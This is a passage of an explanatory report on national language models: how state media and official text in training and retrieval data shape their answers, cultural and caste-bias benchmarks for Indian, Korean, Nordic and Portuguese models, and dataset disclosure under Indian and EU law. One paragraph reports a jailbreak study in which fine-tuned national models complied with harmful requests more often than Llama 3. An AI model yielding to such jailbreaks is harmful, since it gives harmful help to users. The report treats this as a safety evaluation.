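WorldStateMedia records each article's web address and country, so anyone with the dataset could answer these questions by counting articles. The balance may have changed since mid-2024, when the crawls behind the Uyghur figure end. Radio Free Asia cut back sharply in 2025 after losing US government funding, and China has greatly expanded its state radio broadcasts in Uyghur, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *The Uyghur Reader* (2025).

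### When a chatbot looks things up

State text can also affect answers without being used in training, because many chatbots search a collection of documents and put what they find into the prompt. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about which claimant country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. They asked every question in the claimants' languages and in English, and varied the documents the model could search.

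Their measure of bias compares how often an answer agrees with Wikipedia in different languages:

$$\Delta = \frac{C - N}{N}$$

Here $C$ is the rate of agreement when the question is in the language of the country that controls the territory, and $N$ is the average rate for the other claimants' languages. If $C$ were 60% and $N$ were 30%, $\Delta$ would be 100%.

When the models could search only English-language state media from the country whose language the user wrote in, $\Delta$ exceeded 100% for two of the four. The effect was weaker when the articles were in the country's own language. Li and colleagues suspect this is both because models follow English text more readily and because English-language state media, which are mostly written for foreigners, are more partisan. In their case study of Crimea, for example, one Russian article says the peninsula rejoined Russia, while a Ukrainian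 one says Russia annexed it.

Searching the state media of all the claimants together made the answers more consistent across languages but also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia in English. Overall, searching state media reduced agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2. Searching Wikipedia raised it in 7 of 8, which is unsurprising because Wikipedia was also the answer key.

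All four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B) date from 2024. Newer models may be better at recognizing partisan sources, but these results can't show whether they are. The setup is still relevant to public services, because a ministry's chatbot that searches only the ministry's documents relies on one-sided sources, just like the models that could search only one country's media.

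### Three conditions for strong influence

Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution will influence a model most if it produces a critical mass of a particular kind of content, phrases its key ideas consistently, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country. This is a hypothesis, and the study doesn't test each condition separately. It is still useful for deciding which parts of a curated corpus deserve attention.

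A small language easily meets the condition about quantity, but that condition applies to the state's share of the text on a given subject. If the only Dogri text about a welfare scheme comes from the ministry that runs it, a model has no other account in Dogri to learn from, even if the rest of the corpus is folk tales.

Much official text in curated corpora does not meet the condition of consistent phrasing. Legislative debates make up most of Sangraha's named official documents, and in them government and opposition speakers describe the same budget in different words. The Prime Minister's radio talks and ministries' press notices meet the condition better. Removing near-duplicate documents should weaken the effect of reprinted notices, but a slogan repeated in a thousand otherwise different documents will remain. The Llama 2 refusals in IndicAlign probably meet the condition better than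 any government archive, because a single model generated all of them.

The languages on India's list meet the condition about language to different degrees. Dogri and Bodo have little available text and are spoken mostly in India. Bengali, Nepali and Urdu are also used by governments, newspapers and many speakers in other countries. Even a language spoken mostly in one country can have substantial foreign and exile media, as Uyghur does. India's federal system can also help, since a state government and the national government may be run by rival parties and publish in the same language.

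This kind of influence can be welcome, since a parent who asks when a baby needs a measles vaccine usually wants the local schedule. In a smaller study of 41 vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found signs that health institutions also shape models' answers, particularly in languages confined to one country.

### What later training changes

Instruction and preference training can weaken what a model learned from official text. When Waight and colleagues translated their instruction data into Chinese, all three corpora had less effect on answers in Chinese. A national model with good instruction data in its own language might therefore show less of its sources' slant than Llama 2 did.

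The choice of instruction data probably matters as much as the language the data are in. The team used a filtered version of Alpaca, a machine-written dataset that Bhatia and colleagues found had almost no effect on a model's neutrality. Using WildChat instead, which moved Bhatia and colleagues' models strongly towards neutral answers, might have masked more of the effect of the scripted news.

Other recent evidence is mixed on whether later training removes a slant learned in pretraining. Ceron and colleagues found in 2025 that a model's political lean was already present after pretraining, though its later training data leaned the same way. The Thomson project in 2026 greatly changed the neutrality of a finished Chinese model, so developers who want to remove a slant can apparently do a lot. Yet the commercial models that favoured China more in Chinese still did so after extensive later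 training.

A model that gives similar answers in Chinese and English may still be influenced by official text. A company could make the answers match by translating every question into English without the user seeing it. Whatever the model had learned from the official text would then affect its answers in both languages, and comparing them would no longer detect it.

### The missing experiment

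Neither study tests a public language dataset, and both cover India thinly. The 37-country test places India in the lowest press-freedom category. It uses only Hindi for India and counts Urdu and Nepali as the languages of Pakistan and Nepal. WorldStateMedia's country table omits India. Li and colleagues explain that India's state media are mainly radio and television, with little presence on the web. Most of the Hindi pages they found must therefore belong to other countries' broadcasters.

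Chinese scripted news is also an extreme case because the government writes it to persuade, whereas school textbooks and legislative debates have other purposes. The unscripted news in the Llama experiment had a weaker effect and may be more representative of ordinary official text, but it came from newspapers under tight political control.

The direct test would be to train the same model with and without a dataset's official sources. This is difficult in Manipuri because removing those sources would remove most of the text. The model would then write worse Manipuri, which alone might change its answers, and there may not be enough other Manipuri text to replace what was removed.

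A better approach would be to take a larger language and make it artificially scarce. Kannada would suit, because Sangraha has over 8,000 documents from Karnataka's legislature and about two billion tokens of Kannada that aren't synthetic. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Build two corpora of 10 million tokens each, about as much as Sangraha has for Konkani. Half of one is official text. In the other, private text on similar subjects replaces the official half.
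2. Continue the pretraining of one open model on each corpus, several times over with the documents in a different order, to see how much results vary by chance.
3. Give every copy the same instruction training, once with English data and once with Kannada data.
4. Ask all the copies the same questions in Kannada.
5. Have Kannada speakers from different regions and political camps compare the answers without knowing which copy wrote them.

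The questions should cover more than whether the government is doing well. One could be a request for help with a complaint about a broken water pump, to test whether the model treats the user as a citizen with a claim or as an applicant with a form to fill in. Others could test how formal the model's Kannada is, or whether it mentions any remedy besides the responsible office.

The number of questions determines how small an effect the experiment can detect. If the two versions are really equally favourable, the share of comparisons that one of them wins will usually fall within

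$$50\% \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of independent questions. With the 144 that Waight and colleagues used, the margin is about 8 percentage points, enough to detect the effect of scripted Chinese news but perhaps not that of textbooks. With 1,000 questions it is about 3 points.

Cost shouldn't be an obstacle. With three runs for each corpus and two kinds of instruction data, the experiment would produce 12 finished models. The Norwegian team that studied copyrighted text tested 17, and Waight and colleagues chose a model small enough to fit on one graphics processor. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with press notices in place of legislative debates, since the two may have quite different effects.

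The hardest part may be keeping official text out of the "private" corpus. Excluding government websites wouldn't be enough, because companies and news portals copy official text. The researchers would need to compare every document's wording with the official collection, as Waight and colleagues did, and remove the matches before training.

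## Whether national models reflect their own societies

At a government summit in 2024, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that a country's own AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". Ministries that fund national models make similar promises. Such a model could reflect its society by containing more knowledge about the country, or by handling the country's norms as its residents would. Researchers have mostly tested knowledge, which is easier to score.

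### Citizenship questions for ten models

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared ten models in six languages in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*. They counted a model as sovereign if a domestic company or institution built it, largely on local data, as an alternative to the dominant English-centred models. Companies built most of the models that fit this definition, including Alibaba's Qwen2 and Naver's HyperClovaX. The model closest to a public project, which the team tested in Norwegian, is a Nordic version of Meta's Llama 3 from AI Sweden, a national research centre.

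The team collected 787 multiple-choice questions, between 100 and 227 per language, from naturalisation tests, school and civil-service exams, and existing test sets. Most concern history, society or geography, though 64 of the Chinese and Thai questions cover subjects such as mathematics and science. The table shows each national model's score in its home language, or the nearest language tested, beside the scores of two American models.

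| National model | Language | Score (%) | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2 72B | Chinese | 85.3 | 45.9 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | Chinese | 85.3 | 45.9 | 81.7 |
| Mistral 123B | French | 95.2 | 81.9 | 98.1 |
| Ministral 8B | French | 86.7 | 81.9 | 98.1 |
| HyperClovaX | Korean | 71.7 | 37.9 | 87.6 |
| Exaone 7.8B | Korean | 44.8 | 37.9 | 87.6 |
| Typhoon 8B | Thai | 45.8 | 47.1 | 72.7 |
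| Nordic Llama 3 8B | Norwegian | 61.4 | 62.4 | 95.0 |

GPT-4o beat every national model except the Chinese ones. Typhoon and the Nordic model did no better than Llama 3, the model their makers started from, but the differences were only three Thai questions and one Norwegian question.

Across all ten models, the average score was 77.3% in the home language and 65.0% in the others, a gap that was not statistically significant (p = 0.108). This comparison is crude because some of the tests were much harder than others. A fairer one asks how well a model should do on a test, given its general level and the test's difficulty:

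$$\text{expected score} = \text{model's average} + \text{test's average} - \text{overall average}$$

For HyperClovaX in Korean, this gives an expected score of 68.2 + 49.0 − 67.0 = 50.2, but the model scored 71.7. By this calculation, seven of the eight national models scored higher at home than expected, by 4 to 22 points, and Mistral's large model scored exactly as expected.

Home data probably do help, but a relative advantage can be useless to users. The Nordic model beat its expected score by 14 points mainly because it had become worse at everything else, which does not help Norwegians. Compared with Llama 3, it lost 25 points in Thai and 14 in English.

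Chae and colleagues also had 15 native speakers rate anonymised answers to everyday questions, such as what to wear to a Korean wedding, and continuations of a well-known novel from each country. For cultural fit in Norwegian answers, GPT-4o scored 5.0 out of 5, Llama 3 scored 2.9 and the Nordic model scored 1.8. HyperClovaX scored highest for cultural fit on the Korean story, with 4.7 to GPT-4o's 4.3. Thai training clearly improved fluency, with Typhoon's answers scoring 3.0 and Llama 3's scoring 1.0. Each country had only two or three raters, so the small gaps mean little.

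The safety results were worse. The team combined ten harmful requests with 75 "jailbreak" prompts, designed to trick a model into answering. Llama 3 complied in 15.6% of the 750 attempts, and Typhoon and the Nordic model complied about two to three times as often. These results look more like accidental damage from further training than a Thai or Nordic view of what a chatbot should refuse, although a government may have good reasons to change Llama 3's refusals, which are an imported value.

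### Portugal's AMALIA and the moral category of authority

Portugal released AMALIA, a publicly funded model for European Portuguese, on 1 July 2026. That month, Pita (2026), in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, tested whether social scientists could use it to label texts. The task was to decide whether a post expresses "authority", a category in moral foundations theory. A post qualifies if it takes a stance on obedience or order, judges a powerful person's fitness for their role, or defends or rejects hierarchy or tradition. Naming a president or disagreeing with his tax policy isn't enough.

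The test used 748 posts from the website Reddit. Annotators had already labelled the English originals, and Pita had other language models recast them in colloquial European Portuguese, with checks by software and a native speaker. Agreement with the annotators was measured by

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of posts correctly labelled as authority, $FP$ the number wrongly given that label and $FN$ the number missed. AMALIA scored 0.711 with Portuguese instructions. Two multilingual models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.770 and 0.753 on the same posts with English instructions.

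None of these scores is very high. Exactly half the posts carry the authority label, so a program that applied it to every post would score 0.667. The human annotators disagreed about 369 of the 748 posts.

The result is a poor guide to Portuguese norms, because the labels come from the people who annotated the English posts. If Portuguese readers are less likely to see a complaint about a boss as rebellion, a model that labelled posts as they do would score lower. The two models compared with AMALIA are also eight to thirteen times its size. A comparison with EuroLLM-9B, the European model AMALIA is based on, would have better isolated the effect of the Portuguese training, but the study doesn't include one.

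Pita leaves open whether Portuguese instructions help AMALIA apply the definition of authority. To test this, Pita split the definition into yes-or-no questions and combined the answers by a fixed rule:

$$(D \land (A_1 \lor A_2)) \lor A_3$$

Here $D$ means that the post refers to an authority or the social order, $A_1$ that it takes a stance on obedience, $A_2$ that it judges someone in power, and $A_3$ that it takes a stance on hierarchy or tradition as a value. If a model is using the definition, its combined answers should agree with the annotators about as well as its single overall answer does. For GPT-OSS, agreement was only 0.028 lower with the combined answers.

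AMALIA's score fell far more on the 448 posts reserved for the main test, by 0.358 with Portuguese instructions and 0.436 with English ones. With Portuguese instructions, it identified a reference to authority or the social order in only 18% of the posts. Another language model reviewed 46 posts that AMALIA had wrongly labelled as authority and attributed most of the errors to shortcuts, such as applying the label because a post expressed moral outrage or merely mentioned a powerful person.

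Portuguese instructions reduced the loss by 0.078, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.163. Pita had decided in advance to count the effect as supported only if the interval excluded zero, which it does not. Testing about a thousand posts might show whether the effect is real.

### Caste, religion and region in Indian models

*BharatBBQ* (Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya, 2025) contains the most useful bias test of an Indian model. Its questions describe two people and ask which one fits a stereotype. In one, Aman Agarwal and Kiran Chauhan discuss money, and the model is asked who is business-minded. Agarwal is a surname associated with the Baniya, a trading caste, but nothing in the story answers the question, so the right answer is "unknown". Each story also has a longer version that supplies the answer.

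For the stories without an answer, the team calculated the share of responses that follow the stereotype. These are the results in English:

| Model | Caste | Religion | Region |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Phi 3.5 mini (Microsoft) | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Sarvam-1 (India) | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Bloomz 7B (international) | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.57 |

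Sarvam-1, a small early model from Sarvam AI, is in the middle here. Tomar and colleagues found that it was consistently the most biased model in the seven Indian languages.

This measure can make an incompetent model look prejudiced. A model that never answers "unknown" and picks randomly between the two people would score 0.5, and one that picks randomly among all three answers would score 0.33. When the longer story contradicted the caste stereotype, Sarvam-1 still gave the stereotyped answer 29% of the time, against 1–10% for the other models. Random picking would produce 33%, and Sarvam-1 did badly on the test in general, so the 29% may not show prejudice.

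The company's newer Sarvam-M did better than Sarvam-1 in every language, averaged over all 13 test categories. It scored 0.22 in Hindi, against 0.32 for Sarvam-1, and 0.17 in Tamil, against 0.39 (lower is better). Sarvam-M is also much larger and built on a French model, so the improvement can't be attributed to Indian data alone.

India's electronics ministry, which pays for Bhashini, has published its own test, *Inspect India Evals* (2026). Sarvam-M scored 60% for unbiased answers and Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 100%. On knowledge of India's constitution, history and public services, Sarvam-M scored 60% and the foreign models scored 10–30%. But the ministry used only five questions per test, so the gap on bias is two answers. It describes the results as preliminary and recommends using at least 50 questions.

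Less evidence has been published on BharatGen. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists the tests reported for BharatGen's models PARAM-1 and PARAM-2. These tests cover cultural knowledge, school subjects and reading comprehension, but none measures caste or religious bias. Indian developers have no common test, so their published scores are hard to compare.

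AI4Bharat's Indic-Bias is a much more detailed test, covering 85 castes, religions, regional groups and tribes with 20,000 scenario templates that people checked by hand. *FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 14 models, all American or French. When the models had to say which of two otherwise identical crime stories was more plausible, they picked the one about a Dalit nearly 70% of the time and the one about a Brahmin less than 35% of the time. Although AI4Bharat manages Bhashini's data, the study did not include any Indian models.

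### Problems with surveys and translated tests

Another approach is to ask a model questions from an opinion survey and compare its answers with the public's. In 2024, Kazemi and colleagues did this with the World Values Survey in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*. They found that the amount of digital text in a language explained 44% of the variance in how well GPT-4o matched national values. This gave funders a reason to expect that more text would produce a closer match. But the finding is a correlation, and it comes from a model that newer ones have overtaken. Countries whose languages have a lot of text online also tend to be richer and better studied, and the amount of text left more than half of the variance unexplained.

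A model can also match a country's average opinion without agreeing with anyone who lives there. For example, if half the country answers 2 on a ten-point scale about divorce and the other half answers 8, a model that always answers 5 matches the average. Comparing the whole spread of answers is better, though a chatbot still gives each user only one reply. People may also want a chatbot to be more neutral than they are, which a survey of their own opinions doesn't measure.

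Small groups have almost no effect on national averages. Goa has about 0.1% of India's population, so if every Goan took the opposite view from everyone else, the national figure would move by about 0.1 percentage points.

*AmchiBias* (2026) tests for stereotypes about Goan groups in English and Konkani, which has its own caste terms, such as *Bamon* for Brahmin and *Chardo* for a local caste comparable to Kshatriya. In English, two older models for Indian languages, Google's MuRIL and AI4Bharat's IndicBERT, showed 16 and 20 percentage points less bias about specifically Goan groups than about groups known across India. This may reflect scarce training data more than fairness, since a model can't repeat stereotypes about groups that hardly appear in its data. More Konkani data could therefore improve a model's coverage of Goa but worsen its results on such a test.

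Translation causes further problems. About half of *BharatBBQ*'s 323 question templates came unchanged from an American test, although *BharatBBQ* kept only stereotypes that were also documented in India, and all 25 caste templates are new. The team translated everything from English with AI4Bharat's IndicTrans2, so the Tamil version contains the same stereotypes as the Odia one. IndicTrans2 also produced most of the text in Sangraha. A model trained on Sangraha might handle such questions more easily than real Tamil, which would inflate its score.

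The language of a question can also change the result. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) reports that six open models had average bias scores of 1.46 in Bengali, 1.41 in Hindi, 1.40 in English and 1.38 in Tamil. It concludes that safety training works better in English. The Bengali score supports this, but the scores in Tamil and Marathi were slightly lower than in English, and such small differences could come from the wording of the translations.

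The hardest problem is that knowing a norm is different from endorsing it. Someone studying for a naturalisation test learns the official answer about equality or the monarchy, whether or not she agrees with it. A model that passes Chae and colleagues' Norwegian test may likewise identify what Norwegians are supposed to believe and still give advice that few of them would give.

*IndRegBias* (2026) tests knowledge of this kind by having models identify regional prejudice in Indian social media comments. On a test set of 5,000 comments, Sarvam-M was right 56% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. A low score means that a model misses insults or flags comments that contain none. The test doesn't measure whether the model would itself insult people from a particular region, such as Bihar.

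A model can sometimes score better on a bias test by departing from its society's views. Caste prejudice is common in India, so a model that reproduced public opinion would fail *BharatBBQ*. Most funders presumably want a model that understands the prejudice but doesn't act on it. That goal is defensible, but it requires choosing which of a society's norms to follow, and a "cultural alignment" score doesn't show which ones were chosen.

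### Weak data or weak tests

The disappointing results could mean that national data has little effect on a model, or that the tests and models are too small to show the effect.

| Model | Starting point | Known training data |
|---|---|---|
| AMALIA | EuroLLM-9B | 5.8 billion tokens from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive; Portuguese instruction data mostly written by Google's Gemma 3 |
| Typhoon, Nordic Llama 3 | Llama 3 8B | Selected Thai or Nordic text |
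| Sarvam-M | A French model | Answers written by DeepSeek R1 and adapted for India |
| PARAM-1 | None | Hindi and English, with a quarter of the corpus for Indian languages; AI4Bharat's IndicAlign |
| HyperClovaX | None | Large Korean corpora |

Most developers of national models don't publish a full list of their data, so the table is incomplete. The evaluations of Sarvam-1 and Sarvam-M don't show whether either model used Sangraha or Bhashini's datasets. Of the Indian models here, only PARAM-1 has a documented link to AI4Bharat's data. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* describes a small model that covers only one of India's regional languages, Hindi.

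Several of these models use national data mainly in the later stages of training, and even those stages include a lot of foreign material. AMALIA's team wrote 200 Portuguese language exercises by hand, plus 156 entries about the model itself. Software ranked the answers in AMALIA's 478,000 preference pairs. If AMALIA answers a question about family duty much as Gemma would, the similarity would be weak evidence about the effect of Portuguese text, because Portuguese people wrote so few of the example answers.

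The tests are also too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ between two models that each get about a share $p$ of the answers right, a tester needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

questions. For a difference of 5 percentage points with scores near 50%, that is 1,568. Comparing the models question by question would reduce the number, but the Norwegian test had only 101. At that size, a tester could reliably detect only a gap of about 19 points, far more than a modest amount of Nordic text is likely to produce.

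Other evidence also indicates that national data can change both a model's knowledge and its opinions. Qwen2 7B, trained with a strong focus on Chinese, matched the much larger Qwen2 model and beat GPT-4o on the Chinese questions. In the experiment with Chinese government news described earlier, at most 3.3 million tokens changed Llama 2's responses about China.

The weak results are therefore better evidence against a particular method: adding some national text to a foreign model and having another foreign model write the example answers. Even for this method, the evidence is strongest on knowledge and fluency. There is almost no evidence on norms, because hardly anyone has asked a representative group of citizens to judge the answers. Chae and colleagues came closest, by having two Norwegians judge them.

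However, GPT-4o's 34-point lead over the Nordic model in Norwegian is far too large to be chance, even in a small test. A ministry that wanted a chatbot with knowledge of Norway could have got better answers from the American model, so it would need other reasons to choose a national one, such as control over the model, privacy or the right to inspect it.

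## Disclosure, law and the right to object

A ministry that pays for a national model can usually inspect it, but a citizen who objects to one of the model's answers has to rely on what the ministry and its contractors publish, though she may have a legal right to request more. If a dataset caused the answer, she then has to find someone who can change the dataset.

### What Bhashini promises

Bhashini's *Data Sharing Policy* commits the mission to publishing its training and test data under CC BY 4.0, a licence that lets anyone reuse the data for any purpose if they credit the source. Bhashini will also link to the original source "where possible". It may restrict a new dataset to Indian start-ups and researchers for up to six months to give them a head start.

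Open release is the most useful part of the policy, because a critic who can download the data can count what is in it. The delay before release makes this less useful, since a company could launch a chatbot trained on a dataset months before outsiders can check the data. Source links help critics check only the text that Bhashini kept, not the text it left out.

Under the policy, a ministry or other public body can tell Bhashini not to use one of its websites, and a copyright owner can do the same for other published material. Bhashini then removes the material from its published datasets within 15 days. People who appear in public recordings can apparently opt out too, but the policy sets no procedure or deadline for them.

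Someone who only speaks the language has no such right. The opt-out wouldn't let her correct a label, restore a dialect story or add another newspaper anyway, because it only removes text. Removing text can also make a dataset less balanced. If a state assembly opted out, the opposition's speeches would disappear along with the government's. An opt-out also doesn't affect models developers have already trained or copies they have already downloaded, since nobody can revoke a CC BY licence from people who follow its terms.

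### What one catalogue entry reveals

AI4Bharat's entry for Sangraha in AIKosh, the government's catalogue, shows how much a reader can learn from official documentation.

| Question about curation | Answer in the AIKosh entry |
|---|---|
| How much text is there in each language? | Token counts for the 22 scheduled languages and English |
| How much of it is synthetic? | A separate count for each language |
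| What kinds of source does it use? | Websites, PDFs, transcripts, older web collections and English Wikimedia |
| How did AI4Bharat filter it? | A mention of the perplexity filter, with links to the paper and code |
| Who may use it? | Anyone, under CC BY 4.0 |
| Which publishers supplied the text? | None named |
| Who approved the websites, and by what criteria? | Only that they are "human-verified" |
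| What did the filters remove? | No information |
| Which dialects does it cover? | No information |
| Who paid for it? | No information |
| Where can a reader complain? | No contact given |

The paper and code fill some of these gaps. *IndicLLMSuite* gives the three grounds for rejecting a website, acknowledges the funders and counts many documents by source. Anyone can read Setu's rules and word list. But readers still can't work out how much of the Manipuri text is official, or read a sample of what the filters discarded. A list of approved websites wouldn't show how much is official unless it gave the number of tokens from each site.

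Probably few developers see the AIKosh entry. It shows 37 downloads, compared with about 8,000 in one month for the copy on Hugging Face. Documentation is more likely to reach users if it is included with the data.

In *Building an Open and Responsible Voice Technology Ecosystem*, Kaur, Mathew and colleagues point out that some Indian teams building speech datasets record only a few facts about each speaker, while others also note dialect, literacy and social background. As a result, nobody can compare how well two datasets represent rural speakers. The report, which has a foreword by Bhashini's chief executive, calls for shared standards and independent quality checks.

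### What Indian law adds

Indian citizens can ask for unpublished records under the Right to Information Act of 2005. The Act covers public authorities, including the electronics ministry and IIT Madras, and normally gives them 30 days to reply. A citizen could request a contract with a data supplier, the instructions given to reviewers or a list of the websites those reviewers rejected, and could appeal if refused.

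The Act only gives access to records that exist. If nobody has counted the Manipuri tokens by publisher, the ministry doesn't have to produce that count. The Act also exempts trade secrets and personal information, so a request for annotators' names would probably fail, though a request for the instructions they were given should have a better chance. The Act doesn't normally cover private companies. Sarvam AI trained its models on government computers, but a citizen could probably get its internal safety specification only if a public body held a copy and agreed to release it.

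Authorities must also give people reasons for administrative decisions that affect them. This duty probably does not extend to a volunteer rejecting a website or an annotator preferring one answer to another.

Members of Parliament can question ministers, who answer publicly. A member from Jammu could ask what share of Bhashini's Dogri data comes from official sources. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits government spending, could check whether the mission received the hours of speech it paid for, but is less likely to ask whether the example answers are too deferential to officials. The electronics ministry's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 list accountability as a principle, but they are voluntary and don't entitle anyone to an explanation of a dataset.

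India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers a different objection, that personal data were used without consent. A developer normally needs consent unless the person has made the data public or the law requires somebody to disclose them. The Act also exempts research that follows set safeguards and doesn't lead to decisions about a particular person, but Kaur and colleagues find it uncertain whether AI training qualifies. The Act can help a Bodo speaker who never agreed to the use of her voice, but not one who thinks the dataset treats her dialect as a mistake.

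Copyright owners may soon lose some of their power to object. A government committee has proposed a mandatory licence that would let developers train on any lawfully acquired work without asking the owner, in return for royalties paid through a central body. A Konkani publisher, for example, could no longer refuse. This might improve a model's values, because newspapers and recent books could enter datasets that now rely on official text. Kaur and colleagues expect it to be difficult to set fair rates and share out the money, particularly since many works are unlikely to be registered.

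### The EU's training summary

The main disclosure duty in European law covers models instead of datasets. The AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. Open-source models need a summary too. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027.

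The form covers every stage of training. Providers have to give:

- the languages in the data and the approximate amount of text;
- the names of large public datasets;
- the websites from which they scraped the most text;
- the models that wrote any synthetic text;
- whether they licensed private data;
- a description of other sources, such as answers written by annotators;
- the steps they took to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content.

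For a small language, the answers can be almost empty. Providers choose one of three ranges for the amount of text, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They have to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public text they used. Suppose a provider trains on 251 billion tokens of public text, as much as Sangraha contains, and 7.4 million of them come from a separate Manipuri dataset. Its share is

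$$\frac{7.4\text{ million}}{251{,}000\text{ million}} \approx 0.003\%$$

or a thousandth of the threshold. The provider could cover it with a general description, although that dataset may supply all the model's Manipuri.

The list of scraped websites has a similar weakness. It covers only the top 10% of domains by amount of text, or for smaller companies the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. In a multilingual crawl, most of the largest sites will be in large languages, so the list may leave out many sites in smaller ones.

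Providers can also leave out the exact mix of sources. The section on illegal content excludes "data selection practices", so a provider needn't mention a perplexity filter there. The form also doesn't require providers to list the documents that a chatbot searches when it answers, which could include a ministry's entire archive.

Public datasets mostly fall outside this law. AI4Bharat and HPLT don't have to provide summaries of their corpora, though a provider that trains a model on one may have to name it. The Act also exempts models used only for scientific research, but a university that releases a model for general use probably can't rely on this exemption.

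The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and has opened a complaint tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

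Any person or organisation can complain about a suspected breach, as *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A Maltese speaker could therefore object that a provider's summary leaves out the scraped websites. But this part of the Act won't help her if the websites are listed and she thinks they were a bad choice, because it requires providers to describe their data, not to justify it.

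Many providers were slow to publish summaries. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 when it published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) in August. It complained that providers were vague and didn't name the websites they crawled. By early December, it had found 80 summaries but couldn't find any for another 46 models that seemed to need one (*GPAI Training Transparency*, 2026).

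The lab grades each summary using 242 checks from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The grades measure how well a provider completed the form, not how well it chose its data. Bria AI got an A for usefulness partly because it used only licensed data, for which the form requires very little detail.

### Reading Poland's summary

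The Polish Ministry of Digital Affairs is the official provider of the PLLuM family of Polish models. It put 14.5 million zloty (about €3.4 million) into the project, according to the OECD. In May 2026 the ministry published a summary of training content, *Wzór publicznego streszczenia treści treningowych dla modeli AI ogólnego przeznaczenia*, which covers three pretrained models that the developers adapted from models by Google, Meta and Mistral.

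The summary discloses one choice that affects the model's values. The developers wanted as wide a range of texts as possible and clearly raised the share of only one kind, official documents. They collected these from government websites and from the bulletins in which Polish public bodies publish their records. Official text dominated in the Dutch GPT-NL project because it was easy to get, but the Polish developers deliberately gave it extra weight.

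That makes sense for a model meant for public administration, since a tax office's drafting assistant needs to know official Polish. The same model may be less suitable for a pensioner who wants plain advice about a dispute with the tax office.

The developers also used a classifier to select English Wikipedia articles connected with Polish culture. This looks better suited to a national model than translating English articles in bulk, but somebody had to decide what counts as Polish. The summary doesn't describe how the classifier would treat articles on Yiddish theatre in Warsaw or Silesian miners, for example.

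Two foreign models, China's DeepSeek-V3 and France's Mixtral, generated synthetic text for PLLuM. The ministry couldn't establish that either model had a training summary, so a reader can't trace that text further. The ministry doesn't state how much text the two models generated or on what subjects. Annotators wrote other examples or corrected the answers of open models, but PLLuM's summary doesn't include the annotators' instructions.

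The summary gives a telephone number and email address for the Polish Ministry of Digital Affairs, so critics know whom to contact, but they can't tell from it whether official documents make up 10% or 60% of the text. They couldn't count the documents themselves in May 2026 either, because the ministry's Hugging Face page had models but no public datasets. The AI Accountability Lab gave the summary a B+ for transparency and a C+ for usefulness.

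Switzerland's Apertus is easier to check. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) answers "yes" to the questions about crawlers and synthetic data without giving details, but it names and links to the main public datasets for version 1.5. The institute has also published much of the code for preparing them. One of those datasets is FineWeb2, in which Li and colleagues counted pages from state media. Open data are more useful than a well-completed form for this kind of question, because an outsider could repeat the count on the text used for Apertus, whereas only the ministry and its partners could repeat it for PLLuM.

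### Governments, companies and voters

Defenders of public curation argue that somebody will set a model's defaults, and that without public money it will be a foreign company. *Addressing Historical and Contemporary Inequalities in Low-Resource Languages* (Antonijević Ubois, 2026) gives the reasons ten researchers and practitioners want models trained on Serbian. One of them, a data scientist, argues that "what isn't in the data won't be in the model". Another compares language technology to electricity. Her team failed to get state funding two years running, and reviewers asked why they should develop resources for such a small language when everyone works in English. All ten work in the field and have an interest in its funding, but a company deciding whether to invest in Serbian might well ask the same question as the reviewers.

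GPT-4 described Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims, as disputed territory. This contradicted the South Korean government's position and encouraged the country's efforts to build national models, according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026). Defenders of these models can fairly argue that Koreans can vote out their government but not OpenAI's board.

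Critics could use the same example. If a model is trained to agree with the ministry and its answer to a student is that there is no dispute, she learns government policy instead of a fact about the two countries. She may also trust the model more than she would a ministry leaflet. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that people often give language models more credit than they deserve.

In *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (2026), the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril sees a long history behind such projects, recalling that Moscow required Soviet languages to use Cyrillic in the mid-1930s. In 2022, Spain allocated €1 billion over five years to a plan for its languages. Kayser-Bril thinks the plan is partly meant to dominate AI services in Latin America, and that its support for Basque and Catalan may be a way to outdo regional governments that want independence.

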